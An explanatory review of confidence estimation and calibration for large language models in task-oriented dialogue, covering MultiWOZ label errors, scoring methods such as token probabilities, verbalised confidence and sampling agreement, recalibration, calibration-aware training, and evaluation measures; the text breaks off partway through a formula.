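# Confidence Estimation and Calibration for Large Language Models in Task-Oriented Dialogue

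## What is a confidence score in a task-oriented dialogue system?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a conversational program that completes a defined task for its user, such as booking a train or refunding an order. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that one of the system's outputs is correct. The system can go ahead when the score is high, and check with the user or pass the conversation to a human operator when it is low. Large language models now do much of the understanding and acting in such systems. Their output tends to be fluent and well-formed even when it is wrong, so the wording alone is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

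### The dialogue loop and a running example

A task-oriented dialogue system runs the same steps each time the user writes or speaks. The first component turns the conversation so far into a structured record of what the user wants, called the dialogue state. The system uses this record to query a database or call an outside service, such as a rail timetable. A component called the policy then chooses the next move, such as offering a train or asking for a travel day, and a last component puts that move into words. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the usual architecture. In its account, the state feeds directly into the calls to outside services, so an error in the state can lead to a wrong booking.

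Suppose a customer writes "I need train reservations from norwich to cambridge", and a language model returns this state:

- departure = norwich
- destination = cambridge
- bookpeople = 2

The sentence and the state both come from *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (Sun, Dey and colleagues, 2024), where they appear in a prompt for a model to estimate how likely the state is to be correct. The first two values are right, but the third has no source because the customer never gave a number of travellers.

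Each named field is a slot. The train task in Sun and colleagues' prompts has six slots: departure, destination, day, leaving time, arrival time and number of people on the booking. Dialogue state tracking (DST) means predicting the state after each user turn. Sun and colleagues use two prompts per turn, one to pick the domain (such as train or hotel) and one to fill that domain's slots from the latest utterance. Values from earlier turns carry over automatically, so the invented 2 stays in the record until something removes it.

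The value 2 for the number of people is a hallucination, meaning output that seems plausible but is false or unsupported by the conversation, the database or the policy. It does harm only if nobody catches it. The system might reply that it has found a train from Norwich to Cambridge for two people and offer to book it. If the customer checks the stations but overlooks the number and says yes, they have accepted a wrong output, which researchers call over-reliance.

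Two measures are commonly used to score the predicted state. Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is the share of turns in which the whole state is exactly right, so this turn scores zero, as does every later turn in which the 2 remains. Slot F1 gives partial credit. Two of the three predicted pairs are right (precision 0.67) and both of the pairs that should be there are present (recall 1.0), so slot F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8. The two measures can differ widely. The most accurate tracker in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the task, reached a slot F1 of 88.3% but a JGA of only 44.6%.

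A single score for the whole state could show only that something may be wrong, not which value is doubtful. Sun and colleagues therefore give each slot-value pair its own score, so that the system can confirm the uncertain slots and leave the rest alone. For the Norwich customer, useful scores might be 0.97 for the departure, 0.96 for the destination and 0.30 for the number of people (invented figures), and the system should then ask how many are travelling. Such scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 80% of all outputs with a score of 0.8 are right.

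### MultiWOZ and its labels

Nearly all research on confidence in dialogue states relies on *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 10,438 written conversations between crowdworkers, one playing a tourist in Cambridge and the other a clerk at an information centre. The tourist followed a script of goals, such as a four-star hotel in the centre for three people and five nights. The clerk, or "wizard", entered the tourist's wishes into a web form that searched a database, and those entries became the labels for the dialogue state. Just over 7,000 of the conversations span several domains, and these average about 15 turns, counting both speakers. Version 2.2, which Sun and colleagues used, has 8,420 dialogues for training, 1,000 for development and 999 for testing.

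The people who labeled MultiWOZ were busy with another job at the time, which made mistakes likely, and the labels had many. Zang and colleagues found what they call hallucinated values, which nobody had mentioned up to that point in the dialogue, in 3,128 turns across 948 dialogues of version 2.1. In one, a user asks only for the hospital's address, but the label adds a department, the acute medical assessment unit, which apparently came from the clerk's database screen. Other labels recorded a restaurant before the user had accepted it, or shifted a time by 15 minutes. Version 2.2 corrects labels in 17.3% of the utterances. It also accepts several spellings of one value, since a user may write "6 pm" where the database has 18:00.

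In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) checked the validation and test sets of version 2.1 by hand, twice, over a month. They changed the state in 41% of the turns. The two most frequent errors were slots filled with values the user had never mentioned and missing labels for things the user did say. All eight trackers they ran scored higher on the corrected test set. The best, STAR, rose from 56.4% to 73.6% joint goal accuracy (JGA). SUMBT reached 49.7% on version 2.2 and 61.9% on version 2.4.

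That difference affects tests of confidence scores. If a tracker correctly leaves bookpeople empty with high confidence, but the label wrongly contains a 2, the test counts this as a confident error. Some of the overconfidence reported on the older versions may therefore come from wrong labels. The JGA figures alone are not enough to tell how much, though twelve points is a sizable difference. Version 2.4 also keeps the training set from 2.1, so a model trained on it still learns from invented values labeled as correct.

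The STAR result also shows why JGA is a severe measure even with clean labels. On MultiWOZ 2.4, STAR's average slot accuracy was 98.85%, including the many slots that should stay empty. The test set has 30 slots across five domains. If errors were independent, all 30 would be right in about 71% of turns, close to the 73.6% that Ye and colleagues measured.

### Doubt about the user and doubt about the model

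Some doubt remains however good the model is, because the user's words allow more than one reading. Ye and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that a hotel "does not need to have internet though". The user may want a hotel without internet or may not care either way, and the two readings call for different slot values. The word "hotel" is also ambiguous. Someone looking for "a hotel with 4 stars" may mean a hotel as opposed to a guest house, or just a place to stay. Ye and colleagues settled such cases by reading the whole conversation, including later turns. Five students who compared the old and new labels tended to go by the conversation up to that point, and the few old labels they preferred mostly concerned this slot. A tracker also has only the conversation so far, so any model should give a confidence well below 1 for a turn like this. This kind of doubt is called aleatoric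 uncertainty, which Sun and colleagues describe as randomness or noise inherent in the data.

Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the limits of what the model has learned. For example, a model may get a place name wrong because the name never occurred in training, even though the user was clear and a better model would have got it right. The invented 2 is another example. The Norwich sentence doesn't give the number of travellers, so the correct state unambiguously leaves that slot empty.

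A single confidence score combines uncertainty from ambiguity with uncertainty from the model's ignorance. A score of 0.5 may mean that the user's sentence has two reasonable readings or that the model hasn't learned enough to interpret it. More training data or a stronger model can reduce ignorance, but only the user can resolve an ambiguity. The difference may not matter much for the system's immediate decision, because asking the user a question helps in both cases. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a better model would make the question unnecessary.

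### Confidence before language models

Designers of spoken dialogue systems needed confidence scores decades ago because speech recognition failed so often. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts the word error rate at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. A single error could make a conversation fail. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2002) reproduces a call in which a flight-booking system asks for the caller's full name and the recogniser turns the answer into "Athens in Akron". The system then asks whether the caller means Athens in Georgia or in Greece, and a few turns later the caller asks to start over. Bohus and Rudnicky's remedy was a classifier that used evidence from the recogniser, the grammar and the state of the dialogue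 to judge whether the system had understood each utterance.

Hazen, Burianek and colleagues, in *Integrating Recognition Confidence Scoring with Language Understanding and Dialogue Modeling*, had tried something similar around 2000 with single words, in MIT's telephone weather service Jupiter. When a caller asked about Paramus Park, New Jersey, the recogniser did not have "Paramus" in its vocabulary and returned "paris". The words around it scored between 4 and 7, and "paris" scored −0.03. (These scores were on an open scale with zero as the cut-off, so they were not probabilities, but they served the same purpose.) On 2,388 test utterances, using word scores and rejecting low-scoring words cut the rate of wrong concepts from 28.5% to 18.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from insertions (concepts the caller had not expressed), which fell from 19.9% to 7.0%, while omissions rose from 6.3% to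 10.6%.

Hazen and colleagues also sorted city names into three groups by score. The system would accept 74% outright, reject about 5% and ask the caller to confirm the remaining 21%. It would accept 34 of the 166 wrong city names without confirmation. Of the 222 confirmation questions, 102 would catch an error and 120 would ask about a name the system had understood correctly. The researchers had not yet tested this with live callers, and they expected its value to depend on how annoying people found the questions.

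A recogniser's score covers one moment and one guess. Belief tracking went further and kept a probability for every possible state of the dialogue, updated after each turn. In the notation that Young and colleagues use, with small changes, the rule is

b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the system's last action and o′ is the recogniser's latest output. The sum carries the old probabilities forward, allowing for the user changing their mind. The middle factor measures how well each candidate state explains the new input, and η rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

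In a spoken version of the Norwich request, with invented figures, the system gives Harwich a probability of 0.5, Norwich 0.4 and all other stations together 0.1 after a noisy first turn. The caller then repeats the request. The probability of hearing the new sound is 0.6 if the caller wants Norwich, 0.3 if they want Harwich and 0.1 otherwise. If the goal has not changed, multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives Norwich 0.60, Harwich 0.375 and the rest 0.025. Norwich moves into the lead without any special routine for corrections because the system kept it as a possibility after the first turn. Young and colleagues note that even a moderate system can have more than ten billion states, so practical versions tracked only the most likely ones or treated the slots as nearly independent.

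Neural networks then made tracking more accurate, but most neural trackers no longer produced this distribution. Van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing What You Know*, observed that the best trackers of the time got just over 55% of MultiWOZ 2.1 turns right and gave full confidence to their wrong predictions too. They took SUMBT, a tracker that still gave a probability to each listed value of a slot, and trained ten copies, each on a different sample of 7,500 dialogues. A value's final probability is the average over the ten copies, so the distribution is flatter where they disagree. They also used label smoothing, which reserves a little probability during training for every value other than the labelled one.

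| Tracker | JGA | Top-3 JGA | Joint calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, standard training | 46.78% | 69.97% | 1.996 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 46.78% | 69.97% | 4.758 |
| Single model, label smoothing | 46.32% | 74.57% | 1.292 |
| Ten models, label smoothing | 48.41% | 84.08% | 0.841 |

The last column measures the gap between confidence and accuracy for whole states, so lower is better. A state's confidence is the probability of its least certain slot, so the Norwich state above would get 0.30. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that rescales all of a model's raw scores by one constant after training, widened the gap. The paper attributes this to applying the same correction to every case.

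The top-3 column may be the most useful for dialogue. It counts a state as correct if the true value of each slot is among the three most likely, for slots with at least five options. The ensemble gained 14 points on this measure but less than two in ordinary JGA. When its first choice was wrong, the correct value was usually ranked just below it, which a system needs in order to ask "Norwich or Harwich?". The paper also reports that the 84% is almost 30 points above the accuracy of the best single-answer trackers, but this is not an equal comparison because those trackers get only one guess. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) passed the tracker's uncertainty to the policy and found that this helped with both simulated and human users.

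### From listed values to generated text

SUMBT could give every value a probability because it worked from a list. Ye and colleagues contrast such trackers, which score all the listed values of a slot and choose the highest, with trackers that generate the value or copy it from the conversation. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) introduced SimpleTOD, a single language model that reads the conversation and generates the state, the next action and the reply as one sequence of text.

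A list of possible values cannot cover every restaurant name or booking time. Lists can also contain duplicates, and Zang and colleagues found that 51% of the hotel names in the MultiWOZ list meant the same thing as another entry. A model that writes free text can produce values that are not on any list, and a large one can take on a new domain from a description of its slots, without any training dialogues.

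A tracker that generates values no longer provides a ready-made distribution over them. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given everything before it. "18:00" and "6 pm" are the same departure time but different token sequences, so the probability of one value may be split across several spellings. The output also leaves out the alternative values. A list-based tracker gives "none" its own probability for bookpeople, and 0.7 on "none" would have been a clear sign that the 2 might be wrong. A generating model writes the slot or leaves it out, without a separate probability for "none". If the model runs behind a company's interface, the developer may not see the token probabilities and then has to get a confidence score from the text alone.

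More recent systems often keep no explicit dialogue state. A current language model can reread the entire conversation at each turn and directly write a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as `find_train(departure="norwich", destination="cambridge")`. The call's arguments replace the slot-value pairs, and a separate record would have to be kept consistent with the conversation. A confidence score may therefore apply to one argument, one call, or the whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in a conversation. The harm an error causes also differs from call to call. If the model invents a second passenger, a timetable search that ignores the number of travellers is unaffected, but the customer pays for two tickets when the model makes the booking call that follows.

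## How do you get a confidence score out of a language model?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so deriving a confidence score from those probabilities takes the least extra computation. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, run it several times and compare the outputs, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. The choice depends largely on whether the developer has access to the token probabilities and activations.

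### Token probabilities

At every position the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. To score a slot-value pair, Sun and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose the model writes the slot name as one token with probability 0.98 and the value as two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.99. The pair scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.922. Sun and colleagues also tried scoring the slot or the value alone, but chose the product because a database query needs both to be right.

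The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this string. No factor is above 1, so every further token can only lower it, and long values suffer. A restaurant name of eight tokens at 0.97 each scores 0.78, while a two-token value at 0.90 each scores 0.81, even though the model was surer at every step of the restaurant name. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would ask about the restaurant and let the shorter value through. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, give the usual remedy, a length-normalised score that takes the geometric mean of the L token probabilities:

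(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The example pair now scores 0.973, while the restaurant name scores 0.97 and the short value scores 0.90. Sun and colleagues' second token score is an average of log-probabilities, which equals the logarithm of the score used here (−0.027 for the example pair).

Averaging can hide a single low-probability token. A ten-token value with one token at 0.30 and nine at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.88 but a product of only 0.27, and the 0.30 token may determine which restaurant the customer gets. Bouchard and Chauhan also test a score that takes the five most likely tokens at each position and measures how concentrated the probability is among them, from 0 when the five are equally likely to 1 when one token has all of it.

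Token scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. However, they apply to one spelling of a value rather than to its meaning, and they can be far too high when a model reasons in text before it answers. The reasoning usually already contains an answer, so the model gives the answer tokens probabilities close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens was badly inflated, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.36. It still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one) of 0.72, the best of the seven methods compared.

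### Verbalised confidence

The developer can ask the model to write a confidence score next to its answer. Sun and colleagues prompt the model for the slot values and a confidence in a fixed format, and a program reads the number from the text. This adds a few tokens to the output and works with any model.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the confidence that models stated with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, mostly on commercial chat models. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for sampling. On science exam questions, the gain was small when the model gave one guess (0.234 against 0.256), but ECE fell to 0.065 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident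 after considering alternatives. It also suits dialogue, because the system can offer the second guess in a clarifying question. Reasoning step by step before stating the confidence did not help in these tests.

The typical failure is overconfidence on hard questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) asked nine models for answers with confidence scores. GPT-4o answered 90% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07, but only 35% of the harder SimpleQA questions, with an ECE of 0.45. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 0.97 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on SimpleQA, a drop of perhaps 17 points while accuracy fell by 55.

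Chhikara also gave the models four options to choose from, and GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA dropped to 0.04. However, one of the options was always correct, which makes the task easier and which few real systems can guarantee. A rail system has a complete list of stations, so the idea might work for the departure slot if the list also includes "not mentioned".

Models that reason at length may express their confidence better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes this to "slow thinking", in which models often write phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" before committing to an answer. However, Damani and colleagues cite other research in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident. It also matters when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a confidence given before the reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve this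 kind of prompt, from one given after the answer, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. A dialogue system needs the second kind to decide whether to confirm a slot value.

### Self-probing and P(True)

Self-probing puts the model's output into a new query and asks the model how likely that output is to be correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with two options. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token for "True".

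For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, and it mostly stayed near 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and worked maths problems than for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than its answers overall.

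Sun and colleagues instead ask for a number from 0 to 1 and a brief reason, so they need only the model's text output. They either ask about the whole state in one query and get a score for each pair, or ask about each slot value in a separate query. For the three pairs in the Norwich state, the first method takes one extra call and the second takes three. In another variant, P(Sufficient), the model judges whether the information so far is enough to determine the answer, which matters mainly in longer conversations.

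A language model tends to assign too much confidence to its own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, placed either in the assistant's earlier message or in the user's. Every model had higher average confidence when the answers were in the assistant's message. The difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". Moving the answer to the user's message reduced ECE by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively.

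The researchers planted these answers, including wrong ones the model might never have chosen, so the effect may differ for answers a model produces itself. Either way, the fix only requires changing the prompt. A dialogue system can present the predicted state as material to check, much as Sun and colleagues' prompt does, rather than asking the model to confirm its last message.

### Agreement among repeated samples

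Here the developer runs the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts matching answers. In the formula that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, use for m runs, the confidence in answer a is

c = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a]

where the bracket counts 1 if run j gave answer a and 0 otherwise. Suppose that ten runs on the Norwich request produce bookpeople = 2 three times and leave the slot out seven times (invented figures). The 2 then scores 0.3 and the empty slot 0.7. Sampling thus recovers the probability of "none" that list-based trackers had and that a single generated state lacks.

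Different wordings of the same answer have to be counted together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question and, for most non-mathematical answers, used another language model to reduce each one to a short standard form. For slot values, a rule that converts times and names to the database's spelling may be enough.

Drawing ten samples requires generating about ten times as much text as drawing one, and the resulting estimate is still imprecise. If a model would give a certain value 80% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. More samples don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Tian and colleagues increased the number of ChatGPT samples from 10 to 20 without a meaningful gain in calibration. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common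 misconceptions, confidence scores based on agreement among ChatGPT's answers had an ECE of 0.45.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the vector of activations inside the network, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained a linear one:

confidence = σ(θ · φ)

Here φ is the vector from the model's last layer after it has processed the question and answer, and θ is a set of weights learned from answers marked right or wrong. The sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Running the probe takes almost no time, but training it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

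On HotpotQA, the probe had a good ECE of 0.10 but a poor AUROC of 0.55. A score that stays near the model's average accuracy of 63% for nearly every answer would produce similar results and be little use for choosing which slot to confirm. A full second language model, fine-tuned to judge the first one's answers, reached an AUROC of 0.66, but this method requires running two large models.

Probes also transfer badly to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related score, P(IK) for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They added an extra output to the network and trained it with the rest of the model. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers, and if 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a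 story-completion task, rising to 0.85 once they included that task in training. Damani and colleagues' linear probe also transferred badly, with an ECE of 0.38 on six other datasets. A probe trained on rail bookings would probably need new labels before anyone relied on it for hotels.

### Working without token probabilities

When a provider hides the token probabilities, as with several of Tian and colleagues' models, only some of these methods still work.

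| Method | Works from text alone? | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | Almost none |
| Verbalised confidence | Yes | A few tokens |
| Self-probing with a stated number | Yes | One query per state or per slot |
| P(True) | Only by repeating the query and counting | One short query, or many if counting |
| Agreement among samples | Yes | One full generation per sample |
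| Probe on hidden states | No, it needs the model's weights | Almost none after training |

Counting "True" answers over repeated queries is a weak substitute for the real P(True). In Tian and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT, the counting method had a higher ECE than both agreement among samples and a single stated number on all three datasets. With a closed model, a developer who has enough labelled examples can also train a separate classifier that reads the conversation and the proposed output.

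### Recalibrating the scores afterwards

A confidence score that is consistently too high can be useful once it is corrected. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural classifiers had become more accurate than older ones but also overconfident. The paper compared several corrections that adjust a network's scores without changing the network. Each correction needs held-out labelled examples that resemble the data the system will process in use.

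Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

A T above 1 flattens the distribution. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the held-out set. This penalty grows as the probability assigned to the true answer falls. For a choice between True and False, a T of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76 and one of 0.60 to 0.54.

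Platt scaling fits two constants to a single score. If z is the score's logit, the corrected score is

q = σ(a·z + b)

With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. The shift b can matter for slot values. Suppose that values with a score of 0.4 are right only 20% of the time. A temperature above 1 would move the score up towards 0.5, away from 20%, whereas a negative b can pull it down. Platt scaling also works on a stated confidence s, once the developer has capped any score of exactly 0 or 1 and converted s to a logit, ln(s/(1 − s)).

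Guo and colleagues describe two methods that assume less about the shape of the error. Histogram binning groups similar scores and replaces each one with the observed accuracy of its group. Isotonic regression maps scores to accuracy with a step function that never decreases.

Rescaling confidence scores with a strictly increasing function cannot improve their ranking. If a wrong value scores 0.93 and a right one 0.90, the wrong one still ranks higher afterward. AUROC depends only on how often right values score higher than wrong ones, so it stays the same. The benefit of rescaling is that a threshold of 0.8 then accepts values that each have about an 80% or higher chance of being right.

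Temperature scaling over more than two options is a partial exception. It keeps the order of the options within a prediction but can change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. For example, one prediction might put 0.65 on the top token and 0.01 on each of 35 others, while another puts 0.60 on the top token and 0.40 on the runner-up. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.19 and 0.55, so the second prediction now has the higher confidence. Whether such swaps help depends on the data.

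Better ranking normally takes new information. Sun and colleagues combine three scores with a linear regression fitted on MultiWOZ's validation set:

combined = α · softmax product + β · average log-probability + γ · verbalised confidence

Two values with identical token scores can now get different final scores if the model stated 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. A linear regression can return a number below 0 or above 1, which a logistic regression on the same three inputs would avoid.

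### What post-training does to calibration

A base model is trained only to predict the next token. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through example responses (instruction tuning) followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a version trained on human feedback looked very badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, though they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the same pattern, in which calibration gets worse even as accuracy improves.

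Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models can be well calibrated. If a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Long training on next-token prediction should make such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can estimate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, and part of it remains a conjecture. The argument predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning or after step-by-step reasoning, where the model can't yet predict its answer when it starts.

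Results from more than 650 experiments were largely consistent with this. In one comparison of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. However, base models that reasoned step by step through school maths problems were underconfident rather than overconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

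Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect on newer models, using the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Across six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format, with its marked user and assistant turns, added another 2.7 points. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model. P(True) and verbalised confidence, which both ask the model directly, were also worse after post-training.

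*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3. The post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models, with all three scoring methods and across model sizes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were worse after post-training on every calibration measure they used. Since the model family is the same, the disagreement probably comes from the questions, the prompts or how each team obtained the scores. Most of the evidence still suggests that post-training harms calibration, but a developer can't infer how well a particular assistant is calibrated just from knowing that it was post-trained.

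A base model can help correct a post-trained model's confidence if the base model is better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) recalibrates a post-trained model against a base model without labelled answers, which makes the method attractive where labelled dialogues are scarce. The base model can be much smaller and come from a different company. With a base version of Gemma 3 as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

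### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance earns 0, just like a confident mistake. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raises confidence and worsens overconfidence on maths problems, where the models it tested already had ECEs above 0.3.

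Damani and colleagues found an extreme case of this effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with necessary paragraphs removed. After ordinary training, the model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. An equally accurate model that stated a confidence of 1.0 after every answer would have the same ECE and AUROC.

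Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and changes the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. A correct answer at 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 0.8 costs 0.64. A wrong answer at 0 earns nothing and costs nothing.

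With a Brier score penalty, a model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19 at best, which is worse than the zero reward for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence.

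| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, ECE rose only to 0.09 and the output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Giving the ordinary model the same analysis prompt improved its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models to state confidence, but with much weaker targets. They had a language model rate each turn as easy, medium or hard, then drew a random target between 0.9 and 1.0 for easy turns, 0.8 and 0.9 for medium turns, and 0.7 and 0.8 for hard turns (with 0.5 for anything else). Those targets depend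 on how hard a turn looks rather than on whether the tracker got it right, and the model learns to state at least 0.7 even on hard turns.

Researchers still disagree about whether improving calibration lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that existing methods that train accuracy and confidence together can't fix overconfidence without noticeably lowering performance. Damani and colleagues lost only 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.2 on maths. A maths variant first trained on 500 example analyses was better calibrated than plain RLCR, but its accuracy on unrelated questions was seven points lower.

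The type of training also affects where in the reasoning a confidence score is trustworthy. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured confidence before, during and after reasoning. They found that in models trained by on-policy distillation, where a stronger model gives feedback on the weaker one's own attempts, higher confidence went with lower accuracy during a late stretch of the reasoning. Avoiding that stretch when deciding whether to stop early gained up to 4.3 points under a tight token budget.

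RLCR remains overconfident on data unlike its training data. An ECE of 0.21 is too high for a system that makes bookings without asking the user. When the model gave several contradictory answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1. The training also targets one answer at a time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) surveys this research and finds no earlier method that trains a model to predict whether a long task will succeed.

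## How can you tell whether a confidence score is good?

A confidence score can be judged on calibration, which is how closely its values match how often the outputs are correct, and on discrimination, which is how well it ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. A score can do well on one and poorly on the other. To measure either, an evaluator needs a confidence c for each output and a label Y, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

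### The measures

A score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a confidence score can be calibrated without being informative. A system that gives every output the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which outputs are doubtful.

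Test sets rarely contain enough outputs with exactly the same score to check this definition directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups outputs with similar scores into bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, N is the total number of outputs, acc(m) is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, and conf(m) is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Some papers, including *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023), swap the axes, so overconfident points lie above the line. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, the average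 of c − Y, which is positive when a model is overconfident overall.

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

As in RLCR training, it is lowest on average when each confidence equals the true probability of being right, which makes it a proper scoring rule. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a)

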